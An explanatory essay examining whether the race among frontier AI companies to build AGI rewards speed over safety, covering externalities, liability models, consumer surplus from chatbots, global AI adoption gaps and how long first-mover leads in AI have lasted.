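# First-mover advantage, market competition and humanity's benefit in the race to AGI

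## The claim, its premises and its terms

The claim is that companies competing to build artificial general intelligence gain more from being first than from being careful, so their decisions give too little weight to humanity's interests. Economists, lawyers and AI safety researchers have made versions of this claim, as have the heads of some of these companies. Because the claim is about incentives, it could be true even if everyone at the companies were conscientious.

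Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Such a system could, for example, keep a small firm's accounts, translate its contracts and answer its legal questions as well as the professionals the firm now pays. Companies define AGI differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's definition, which Felstead (2025) quotes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, covers any intellectual task that a human can perform. The claim concerns frontier companies, which train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

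### The argument in five premises

Spelled out as an argument, the claim has five premises:

1. What pays a frontier company differs from what benefits humanity.
2. Being first pays much more than being second.
3. Companies buy speed at the expense of care.
4. Missions, customers, liability and mutual restraint do not make up the difference.
5. A feasible alternative would do better.

If all five premises hold, competition between frontier companies leaves humanity worse off than it needs to be. Premises 1 to 3 describe a pressure on companies, and premise 4 is that nothing else cancels it. Premise 5 is needed to make sense of "too little", because an amount of care is too little only compared with another amount that people could actually bring about. One can accept some of the premises and reject others. For example, car makers do not pay for all the harm that exhaust fumes cause, so premise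 1 holds for their industry, but a car maker that launches a new model a month before its rivals does not usually lock them out of the market.

### The terms, premise by premise

Premise 1 depends on the idea of an externality, which is a harm or benefit that falls on people who are not party to a decision, and for which nobody charges or pays the person who decides. A driver who leaves the engine running outside a school pays for the petrol but not for the fumes that the children breathe. Humanity-wide benefit includes such effects, because it is the sum of the gains and losses to everyone affected by AI, including future people, whether or not they are customers or investors. For a vaccine, it would include the benefit to a neighbour who never falls ill because others took the dose, although she paid the manufacturer nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the company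 had capped its shareholders' returns partly so that it would have no incentive to chase profit without limit and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. That reason assumes that the most profitable choice can differ from the one that most benefits humanity.

Premise 2 is about first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market position that a company gains from arriving before its rivals, compared with arriving second with the same product. For example, the first coffee stall in a new railway station gets the spot by the entrance and the commuters' regular custom before a second stall with identical coffee opens. The definition assumes the same product because a company that wins on quality might have won from second place too. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, also listed the advantages of arriving late: latecomers can free-ride on the pioneer's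 investments, they can wait until the technology and the market are less uncertain, a technological break can give them a new way in, and the established company may be slow to adapt. In a later chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, the same two scholars complained that writing on the subject often treats first-mover advantage as "a birthright in effect".

When first-mover advantage is large, competition becomes a race, in which the reward depends on the order of arrival as well as on quality and price. The second bakery to open on a street can make a living if its bread is good, but an inventor who files for a patent a day after a rival may get nothing, however good the design. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a similar distinction between firms that compete on productivity, which keep roughly proportional positions, and the first to reach advanced AI, which might end up controlling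 entire markets. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also describe a winner-take-all contest, but the prizes they name are market share, access to the best talent and data, and the chance to set industry standards. A company can lose these for a year and win them back, so Premise 2 is much weaker if they are the only prizes.

In premise 3, care means the time, staff and computing power that a company devotes to finding and preventing harm before it trains a model further, uses it internally or releases it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes how care and speed compete for the same resources. A frontier company has to divide its chips between serving customers, research that makes models stronger and research that makes them safer. Time is also scarce, since a rival may release its own model during an extra month of testing.

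The conflict applies only to some kinds of care. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. But preventing rare and highly uncertain catastrophes gives a company no reliable advantage over its rivals. Premise 3 is therefore more plausible for disasters that have never happened than for faults that customers notice quickly.

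Premise 4 concerns the forces that might limit the pressure. Felstead doubts that missions are enough, because he observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly committed to safe development and still have an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share. Grey and Segerie contrast AI with the drug industry, where companies compete hard to reach the market early but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can refuse approval, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer medicines with a proven record. In 2025 they judged that AI companies faced little restraint of this kind.

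A sincere mission to benefit humanity can even make a company go faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "benevolent preemption" for the reasoning of someone who thinks rivals are less careful, and so concludes that the public is safer if he gets there first. If several company leaders believe this about one another, they all speed up and the danger to everyone grows.

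The hope for mutual restraint rests largely on shared hazard, a risk of disaster that any one company can cause and that all companies and the public would suffer. A tenant who falls asleep with a lit cigarette can burn down the whole block, including his own flat, so he has a selfish reason to be careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a disaster that permanently ends the profits of both competing firms, and ask when self-interested firms would slow down without a government to make them. They might not, according to Gan, because each company keeps the gain from its own speed but bears only part of the hazard which that speed adds. Gan also notes that protecting the companies' joint interests would not be enough, because those interests leave out both the benefits to customers and the losses of everyone outside the industry.

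Premise 5 needs a specific alternative. One is a rule that binds every competitor at once, such as a limit on speed or a duty of care. The economists Naudé and Dimitri proposed two others in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), a tax on AI and public procurement of AI. Every alternative has drawbacks, and humanity-wide benefit has to include them. If slower development delays a cure by two years, the patients who die in the meantime count. Another danger, which Fudenberg and Koh report from critics of government intervention, is that new rules would mainly protect the leading companies.

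### Too little care, and benefits that never arrive

Crowding out occurs when decision-makers give a consideration less weight because acting on it would put them at a competitive disadvantage. Most writing on the race is about the harm that results when companies take too little care, such as when a team shortens its tests because a rival has announced a launch date. Crowding out also reduces benefits, because companies leave useful things unbuilt or build them for few people. For example, a company may choose, year after year, to improve its software for banks rather than build a tool that helps village nurses diagnose malaria in a language with few paying speakers.

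Naudé and Dimitri warned both that companies in a hurry might cut corners and produce a poor-quality AGI, and that a self-interested group might win and monopolise the benefits. They connected these dangers with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between the control problem, which is how to make a system do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. Solving one problem does not solve the other. A company could test its model very carefully and sell it only to the rich, or give a badly tested model to the whole world.

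Competition may also affect the two sides differently. It gives a developer reason to test less before a launch, but also to charge less, and lower prices let more people use the product. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic's new top model, released on 9 November, cost a fifth less than its predecessor, and that OpenAI released its own top model eight days later at the same price. Price lists alone cannot establish that rivalry caused the cut. Still, an argument that competition reduces care does not automatically apply to the spread of benefits, and each claim needs its own evidence.

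### Companies and states

The phrase "race to AGI" often refers to a contest between countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, sets out and rejects the view that some state, typically the United States, should invest heavily and give safety lower priority in order to reach AGI first. Naudé and Dimitri used the phrase for a contest between teams, which could be firms, government laboratories or individual inventors. In a footnote, they distinguished it from a conventional arms race, although their abstract opens with the words "an arms race".

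Companies race for profit and market position, while states race for security and power over one another. A legislature can bind every company in its territory with a single law, but no legislature has authority over states, so they have to rely on treaties and threats to restrain one another. Rivalry between states matters to the commercial race mainly when it changes what companies are allowed to do, for example when a government that fears falling behind another country declines to restrain its own companies.

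### Where the claim comes from

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit because they believed that the public would suffer if a commercial entity with proprietary profit motives developed AGI, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. The letter is advocacy, calling for OpenAI to keep to its articles of incorporation, but the founders' choice of legal form fits its account.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI warned that the last stages of AGI development might become "a competitive race" that left too little time to make the systems safe. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a careful rival that came close to AGI first. In the same document, OpenAI also justified taking part in the race. It committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because it believed policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. In *Our principles*,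 Altman (2026) restated the mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity and warned against a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, but he did not mention a competitive race.

In a discussion paper from August 2018, Naudé and Dimitri gave two commercial reasons to race for AGI. The first is that the inventor of the first true AGI would probably take the whole market. The second is that the economic return would be substantial even without that, because about two thirds of national income in advanced economies goes to labour and AGI would make labour much more productive. Their model builds on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and is a contest in which every team pays to take part and only the winner receives the prize.

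People now usually repeat the claim in the form Amanda Askell and colleagues gave it in 2019. Felstead quotes their description of the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they cooperated but each believes it does better by defecting. By September 2026 the heads of several of the companies were calling for slower development or supporting calls for it.

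### The competitors in late 2026

Naudé and Dimitri expected that the number of teams would never be very large, because AGI is so difficult, and at the end of 2026 few companies are at the front. TecAdmin lists new flagship models released between 9 and 18 November by Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company Alibaba (Qwen4-Max). Meta and SpaceX, which owns Grok, also train their own models, but the investment writer Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, considers them less important in the market. Microsoft and Amazon make heavy use of other companies' models. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 major models released during the year up to 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. Observers disagree on who leads. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs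 OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, saw a two-way race between Anthropic and OpenAI, whose best public models tied at about 174 on a capability index from the research institute Epoch AI. Eight days later, Pejic saw a two-way race between Anthropic and Google instead, for financial reasons. Anthropic had just raised a record sum on the stock market, Google owns its chips, data centres and routes to customers, and OpenAI was making far larger losses than Anthropic.

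## What the market pays for and what humanity gains

Premise 1, that what is profitable for a frontier company differs from what benefits humanity, could hold even for a company with no rivals. Such a company has too little reason to wait if it pays for little of the harm it causes, and too little reason to build if it collects little of the benefit it creates. Considering a monopolist first separates these problems from the effects of racing.

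### When a monopolist releases at the right time

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that has developed an AI system but doesn't know whether it is safe. If the system is safe, the company earns a profit and its customers get a consumer surplus, which is the value they get from a product beyond what they pay. A traveller who would have paid $50 for a map that cost her $10 gets a consumer surplus of $40. If the system is unsafe, releasing it causes a disaster. The company pays for part of the harm (its liability), and other people bear the rest.

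The company can release the system immediately, test it first and release it later if it passes, or never release it. Choi and colleagues prove that a monopolist makes the choice that is best for society exactly when

(harm − liability) ÷ liability = consumer surplus ÷ profit

The left side is the harm ratio, the harm the company does not pay for relative to the harm it pays for. The right side is the benefit ratio, the benefit the company does not collect relative to the benefit it collects.

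For example, suppose a safe system earns the company $10 million a year and gives its customers a surplus of $40 million a year. The benefit ratio is 4. If an unsafe system would do $1,000 million of harm and the company would have to pay $200 million of it, the harm ratio is 800 ÷ 200, also 4. The company collects a fifth of the benefit and pays for a fifth of the harm, so whatever is worthwhile for society is also worthwhile for the company. If the company would have to pay only $50 million, the harm ratio is 950 ÷ 50, or 19, and the company releases too early.

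How much too early depends on the tests. Suppose that the company can spend the first of two years testing, that its tests catch 80% of unsafe systems, and that both years count equally. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give these choices, where risk is the probability, before any testing, that the system is unsafe:

| | Release immediately | Test, and release if it passes | Never release |
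|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | risk below 5.9% | 5.9% to 20% | above 20% |
| Company with liability of $200 million | below 5.9% | 5.9% to 20% | above 20% |
| Company with liability of $50 million | below 20% | 20% to 50% | above 50% |
| Company with liability of $500 million | below 2.4% | 2.4% to 9.1% | above 9.1% |

At a 10% risk, testing first gives society an expected gain of $25 million, while immediate release gives it an expected loss of $10 million. A company liable for $50 million expects to make $13 million by releasing immediately and $8 million by testing first, so it skips the tests.

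With liability of $500 million, the company is too cautious. At a risk of 15%, it would shelve a system that had passed its tests, even though releasing it would benefit society. In this model, making the company pay for all the damage it does, as economists often advise for polluters, would hold back useful systems because the company collects only a fifth of the benefit.

The model is less reassuring about the worst disasters because Choi and colleagues assume that the company can withdraw an unsafe system after the first year and prevent any further harm. Early release therefore has value as an experiment, and if the tests caught fewer than half of unsafe systems, society would gain nothing by waiting for them. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that nobody can switch off, because people would discover the danger too late to prevent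 further harm.

Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. With a benefit ratio of 4, the right liability is a fifth of the harm. For a disaster that cost $100 trillion, this would be $20 trillion, which would bankrupt any AI company many times over. The threat of paying $20 trillion deters a company no more than the threat of losing everything it owns. The harm ratio for disasters of this size therefore stays too high whatever the courts decide, and premise 1 is strongest in these cases. Choi and colleagues find that even with liability set correctly, the presence of a second company can make releases come too early.

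### How much of the value innovators keep

The benefit ratio is easier to estimate than the harm ratio because economists have long studied who gains from new technology. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) estimated Schumpeterian profits, which firms make by keeping some of the returns from their innovations, for the American non-farm economy and for major industries. He concluded that innovators kept only a minuscule fraction of what society gained. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier version of his work as putting that fraction at around 3% for the major advances of the second half of the twentieth century.

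A hypothetical example shows how the inventor's share can become so small. A glassmaker finds a method that saves $100 million a year. To win customers, it passes most of the saving on in lower prices and keeps $10 million in the first year. Rivals then copy the method, and the glassmaker's extra profit shrinks by a fifth each year. Over 20 years, the method saves $2 billion, and the glassmaker keeps about $49 million, or 2.5%.

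Nordhaus's estimate is a problem for the view that companies always release too early. If a frontier company kept 3% of the benefit, its benefit ratio would be about 32. Under the condition that Choi and colleagues derived, it would then release too slowly if it paid for even a tenth of the harm it caused. Premise 1 would still be true, because private and public interests would differ, but the usual conclusion that companies need slowing down would not follow.

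The 3% is an average over many ordinary innovations, so it may be a poor guide to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated directly what American users gain from AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked 1,908 users whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. They estimated from the share who refused each sum that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplying by 115 million adult users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which continues the series, puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026. The number of users had grown since March, while the value per user had fallen slightly.

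Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the American surplus with worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion, which makes the surplus roughly 12 times as large. The comparison is rough, because the revenue figure comes from a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner and leaves out sales to businesses. Revenue is also not profit. In an earlier calculation for 2024, Collis compared a surplus of $97 billion with revenue of about $7 billion and concluded that consumers had received about 93% of the gains.

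Valuations varied widely around the average. Half of users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no one's valuation above $500, so the true total could be higher. But the offers were hypothetical, and people who answer online surveys may value digital tools more than others do.

The surplus also measures what users would lose if all AI chatbots disappeared, not what they would lose if the companies competed less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between people who used one tool and people who used several, or between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They suggest that the average user may find it easy to replace one tool with another. If so, users would keep most of the surplus if any one company disappeared, though prices might rise.

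A user's own valuation also leaves out effects on other people. A translator may value a chatbot at $200 a month and lose $2,000 a month in work because her clients have one too. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Carvalho (2025) writes in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that new technology does not automatically make everyone richer. Wages rise or fall depending on workers' bargaining power and on whether the technology replaces workers or makes them more productive.

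Carvalho's main worry is a less likely but much worse case, in which AGI does the work of most people and a few companies control it. Past innovators kept little of the value they created, partly because others could copy them. If nobody could catch up with the leading AGI company, it could keep raising its prices, and customers who relied on AGI for most of their work would have no alternative. Carvalho accepts that this part of his scenario depends on how easily and cheaply rivals can reach the frontier. He sees competition policy as a critical tool for spreading the gains, which is hard to reconcile with treating competition only as a danger.

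### The case for the market

Defenders of competition can point to the falling price of AI. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the price of a fixed level of capability falls about 50-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $10 last year costs 20 cents now. The measured rate differs between tasks, so the figure is better evidence of a steep fall than a forecast for any particular use. The price of the best models can also fall much more slowly. Anthropic, for example, cut the price of its best model by a fifth in November 2026. Customers therefore save far more if they are content with last year's quality than if they always want the newest model.

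Better chips and more efficient software would lower a monopolist's costs too, but the monopolist could keep much of the saving as profit. A company with close rivals loses customers if it does not pass the saving on, so competition increases the share of the benefit that goes to users, even if it also shortens the tests.

Many people pay nothing for generative AI. OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes most generative AI tools as free or nearly free. Their use also spread unusually fast. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic, according to the World Bank report covered in Rediff's *World Bank* (2026). This required no government planning or charitable funding. A company that wants its assistant to become the world's default has a commercial reason to serve a student in Manila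 who may never buy a subscription.

This is strong evidence that a commercial race benefits people other than investors and rich customers. It also means that delaying a useful system harms people who are far from rich. But the free services may not last. OpenAI is still losing a lot of money, so its investors are in effect paying for part of what users receive, and they may later want higher prices or fewer free users.

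### Who uses AI

Low prices have not produced equal use. According to the same World Bank report, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

These percentages understate the difference because they leave out everyone who is offline. Bika (2026), in *2bn still offline as AI era takes off*, reports figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications. In 2026, 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Multiplying the two sets of figures suggests that roughly 23% of all people in high-income countries use ChatGPT, compared with roughly 0.2% in low-income ones.

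Microsoft (2026) estimates how many people use any generative AI product from anonymised data on its own products, adjusted for differences between countries, such as their mix of devices. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the estimated share of working-age people using generative AI rose from 22.9% to 27.5% in the Global North and from 13.1% to 15.4% in the Global South. The gap widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, although in relative terms use grew by about a fifth in the North and only slightly less in the South.

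Most of the obstacles lie outside the AI industry. Bika reports that the median cost of a connection in the least developed countries is 6.1% of average income, and that only 57% of people aged 10 or over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also lists weak electricity supply, skills and institutions. A farmer who cannot charge a phone cannot use even a free chatbot. A single careful company would face the same obstacles, so the race to AGI is not to blame for them.

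Some people do not use AI because they do not want it. IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026) summarises a report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. In 2025, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 in these countries used generative AI, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74. Among the older group, 43% saw no need for it and 12% said they lacked the skills. People with higher incomes and more education also used it more. Low use therefore shows that people are missing a benefit only if they would gain from AI but cannot get it or do not know about it. Lack of awareness is common in poorer countries. In Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026), the median share of adults who had heard nothing at all about AI was 28% in middle-income countries and 9% in high-income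 ones.

### Needs that too few customers can pay for

Markets have a harder time meeting a great human need when the people who have it can pay little, a problem medical research has faced for decades. Suppose a drug company can afford one of two projects, each costing $500 million. The first would relieve hay fever for 10 million people who would pay $200 each, bringing in $2 billion. The second would cure a fatal parasitic disease among 20 million villagers who could pay $5 each, bringing in $100 million. The company would choose hay fever, and so would a competitor, so more competition would produce a second hay fever drug before a cure for the parasitic disease.

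The historical record fits this reasoning. *Drug development for neglected diseases* (Trouiller et al., 2002) counted 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, which kill mainly poor people.

The poor benefit far more from AI products designed for the rich than from medicines designed for the rich. A model that a company trained for bankers can also help a farmer find out what is wrong with his potatoes, at little extra cost, whereas a hay fever drug does nothing against a parasite. The comparison with neglected diseases therefore applies mainly where a need requires its own data, testing or design.

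Small languages are such a case. Models learn a language from text and recordings, and many languages have little of either. To build the tool that would help village nurses diagnose malaria, a company might have to spend $5 million on recordings, translation and trials with nurses. If the language has 50 million speakers and a tenth of them would pay $10 a year for services in it, the company recovers its money in about five weeks. If it has a million speakers and one in a hundred would pay $5 a year, the company earns $50,000 a year, which is too little to justify the investment. Falling computing prices make the tool cheaper to run but do not make the recordings or trials much cheaper.

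The limited evidence on languages supports the same conclusion. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* notes that countries such as Malawi and Laos, where the main languages have little digital text, use AI less even after allowing for income and internet access. Other features of these countries could explain part of the difference. In early 2026, use grew quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, which Microsoft attributes partly to models getting better at Asian languages. Companies improve their products in languages other than English when there are enough customers.

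Governments and charities can fill some of the gaps. The World Bank recommends what it calls "small AI", cheap systems for particular tasks that countries adapt to their own languages and needs. According to Rediff, the World Bank's report also mentions models built from scratch for local languages, including Sarvam AI in India and InkubaLM in Sub-Saharan Africa. These projects become easier as AI gets cheaper, so price competition among frontier companies helps even with needs those companies ignore, although someone still has to pay for the language-specific work.

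Markets also supply too few public goods, which are things that people can use without paying and without leaving less for others. A lighthouse is the standard example, because its owner cannot charge every ship that sees the light. Published AI safety research is similar. A company that publishes a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour in models protects its rivals' customers as well as its own, but it cannot charge the rivals' customers. It therefore has reason to spend less on such research than the research is worth to everyone. In many fields universities make up the difference, but Choi and colleagues observe that independent academics have little influence on the direction of AI research because they lack access to computing power and data.

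People who are not yet born cannot pay for anything. If a company can choose between a product that earns a profit next year and a safety method that mainly protects people in 2080, no customer pays it to choose the safety method. Such work goes unfunded unless governments or donors pay for it, or companies do so under their own pledges to share profits.

The market does deliver cheap, general-purpose help to people who have a phone and an affordable connection and use a widely written language, and this help already reaches far beyond the rich. For ordinary products like these, the companies' interests are close enough to humanity's that the benefits companies aren't paid for could outweigh the harms they don't pay for. Premise 1 is much stronger for disasters too large for any company to pay for, and for needs that require special work and have few paying customers. Adding competitors does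 little to make either more profitable to address.

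## How much being first is worth

Premise 2, that being first pays much more than being second, depends mostly on how long a lead lasts. A company that releases the best AI model might sell more for a few months, until a rival releases a better one. It might dominate the market for a decade or more while its rivals stay in business with some hope of overtaking it. Or it might pull so far ahead that no rival could catch up, however much it spent.

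These prizes differ greatly in size. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If having the best model raised a company's sales from that level by a fifth, a seven-week lead would bring in an extra $1.8 billion, and a ten-year lead about $136 billion, even in a market that never grew.

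Expectations for AGI are even larger. Graylin (2026) reports in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that SpaceX described a potential market of $28.5 trillion to investors. He infers that most of this is the wages of office workers whom AI would replace, because the world spends only $5–6 trillion a year on information technology and software. A company with a permanent lead and a tenth of that potential market would take in $2.85 trillion.

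### How a lead could sustain itself

A company with more users than its rivals learns about its model's mistakes faster. When a programmer deletes a line that the model wrote and types another, she shows the company both the error and the correction. The company can train its next model on millions of such corrections, and the better model attracts more programmers, who supply more corrections.

Several things weaken this effect. A company learns little from the thousandth report of the same mistake, and a law firm may forbid its supplier to train on its clients' files. OpenAI's large number of users also did not keep it ahead. *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) put OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, and Anthropic's at about $1 billion. By June 2026, Axios'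 *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked Anthropic first, largely because it had concentrated early on business customers. Anthropic had trained its models for programming from early on, so its customers may have given it better programming data than the general public gave OpenAI.

AI can also speed up the development of its successor by writing software, designing experiments and analysing results. A company that stays the same number of months behind a rival can then fall further behind in capability. If a company is three months behind the leader, and each generation of models halves the time needed to develop the next, from 12 months to 6, then to 3, and so on, it reaches every generation three months after the leader. For more than 22 months, it is never more than one generation behind. About five weeks later, the leader has reached its seventh generation and the follower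 still has its third.

The halving cannot continue for long if each generation also needs new data centres or experiments that take weeks to run. The follower can also use the leader's best model to speed up its own work if the leader releases it. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and no manufacturer has gained a permanent lead. But people still did most of that work, and a small lead could become permanent if AI did most of it instead.

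Switching costs are the money and effort a customer needs to change suppliers. A bank that has connected an AI model to its records may have to rewrite its instructions, repeat its security checks and retrain its staff before it can use a different one. The supplier can then charge a little more than its rivals, or fall behind them for a few months, without losing the bank.

The evidence on switching costs is mixed. In research for investors, PitchBook (2026) rated the quality of Anthropic's revenue highly because about 80% of it came from businesses. It expected contracts to keep these customers in place, whereas consumers stay mainly out of habit. But Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of the company's customers have no long-term contract and can cut or cancel their spending at any time. Five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue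 in the first nine months of 2026.

For every $100 that customers had spent with Anthropic a year earlier, those same customers were spending about $900 by September 2026, after allowing for those who left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). They wanted more of the product, but the figure doesn't measure how hard it would have been for them to leave.

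Developers switch between models when switching is easy. Vercel is a platform that routes developers' requests to different companies' models. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed 13% of the text on Vercel in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of developers' spending there. Developers probably sent routine work to cheap models and paid for the best ones when a task was difficult. If so, a leading company can keep most of the revenue even after losing most of the volume.

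A leading company can also buy the means to stay ahead. Strong sales attract investors, and the company uses their money to reserve chips. It can then train a stronger model on those chips, while its rivals cannot use them. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. By the end of September it had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace.

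But the money does not necessarily go to whoever is ahead. In its prospectus for potential investors, Anthropic warns that it competes for computing power with much richer companies that develop their own models. Axios suggested in June that Anthropic's lead could be brief, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Large spending commitments are also dangerous for a leader, because it must pay much of the money even if sales stop growing.

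Competitors even supply one another. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI business up to $120.5 billion for computing power under agreements that run into 2029. SpaceX apparently values this income more than the extra chance of reaching AGI first with those chips, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that a few months' lead would decide everything. However, SpaceX may have had more chips than it could use.

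### When a lead grows and when it fades

Data, research, customers and capital could strengthen one another, so they also need to be considered together. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes temporary leads from lasting ones. He calls an initial, time-limited lead a "first-mover advantage". A "decisive economic advantage" is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time for it to matter.

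Sytsma models two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, the hardware to run it and, in some versions of the model, capital. Better AI encourages wider use, experience from use improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But knowledge also spreads to the follower, and hardware shortages or slow investment hold back the leader.

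A simplified example shows why it matters that quality and use reinforce each other. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead in both, and imitation alone would halve each gap every year. Each point of either gap also adds a fixed amount to the other gap the following year. If that amount is 0.3 points, both gaps shrink to 8 points after one year and to about 1 point after ten. If it is 0.6 points, both grow to 11 points after one year and to about 26 after ten. Moderately stronger feedback can therefore make a lead grow instead of fade. If quality increased use but use did not improve quality, both gaps would eventually disappear.

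Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely different assumptions. The follower catches up in some, but in others even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. AI that rapidly improves itself is enough to produce this dominance, but Sytsma finds that experience from use and reinvested income can together produce it without rapid self-improvement. The follower can delay or avoid this slower kind of dominance, especially if it acts while the gap is small, but it can do much less once self-improving AI has created a large gap.

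When applied to companies, the model probably exaggerates how easily a lead becomes permanent. An economy that falls behind has less income to invest, whereas a company that falls behind can raise money from outside investors or, like Google, draw on profits from other products. Engineers can also take their knowledge to a rival company more easily than an economy can import it. A government can break up a dominant company or make it share its technology, but no authority can do this to a foreign power.

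Sytsma also assumes that people can deploy AGI reliably and that it can replace human labour perfectly, although he finds that dominance remains possible with imperfect replacement. He recommends watching how quickly deployment grows, how heavily the leader invests in hardware and how much its models improve through use, rather than waiting for AI to pass a test. For a company, the warning sign would be that each lead lasts longer than the one before and makes the next easier to win.

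### What became of earlier pioneers

Montgomery and Lieberman's 1988 article grouped the advantages of moving first under technological leadership, control of scarce assets, and customers' switching costs. In AI, the counterparts are better research tools, reserved chips, and software that a bank would find hard to replace. The article explained how pioneers could benefit, but not how often they did.

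Many early studies of first-mover advantage relied on surveys in which managers reported whether their own firm had been a pioneer. This method makes pioneering look safer than it is, because the surveys miss pioneers that went bankrupt, and managers of a market leader may sincerely but wrongly believe that their firm came first.

In *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis tried to avoid both problems by reconstructing each market's history from older publications. They examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories, including firms that no longer existed. Of the pioneers, 47% had failed and only 11% still led their markets, and their average market share was 10%. Firms that were leading when a market began to grow did much better, with 8% failing and an average share of 28%. These early leaders had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. In disposable nappies, for example,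 Chux was on sale decades before Pampers.

These results depend on how one defines a market. Someone who starts the history of AI assistants with the simple chatbots of the 1960s will name a different pioneer from someone who starts with ChatGPT. The long gap before the early leaders arrived also suggests that many pioneers entered markets that barely existed yet. AI companies with billions of dollars in sales are in a different situation.

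In *The Half-Truth of First-Mover Advantage*, Suarez and Lanzolla (2005) argued against generalizing about pioneers, because a lasting advantage is most likely when both the technology and the market change slowly, and least likely when both change fast. A company that made the best vacuum cleaner could sell it for years before anyone offered something much better. In AI, both the technology and the market change fast, so history gives AI companies little reason to expect lasting dominance. But AI may help to invent better AI, which vacuum cleaners could not do for their own successors, so history is a poor guide to what AI-driven research might do.

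### How long leads in AI have lasted

Leads in AI have been short so far. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Open-weight models lag closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's services, by about four months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Hürriyet Daily News.

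Because models of similar quality soon become cheap, the leader can charge a high price mainly to customers who need the best model now, such as a software company racing to release its own product.

Short leads so far do not rule out a permanent one later. Counting how often the leader changed does not measure how far ahead each leader was, and the lag in particular skills, such as programming tasks that take days, can be longer than the average. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies use only internally, where a lead built on AI-driven research would probably appear first. Above all, the record mostly covers a period in which people did most of the research.

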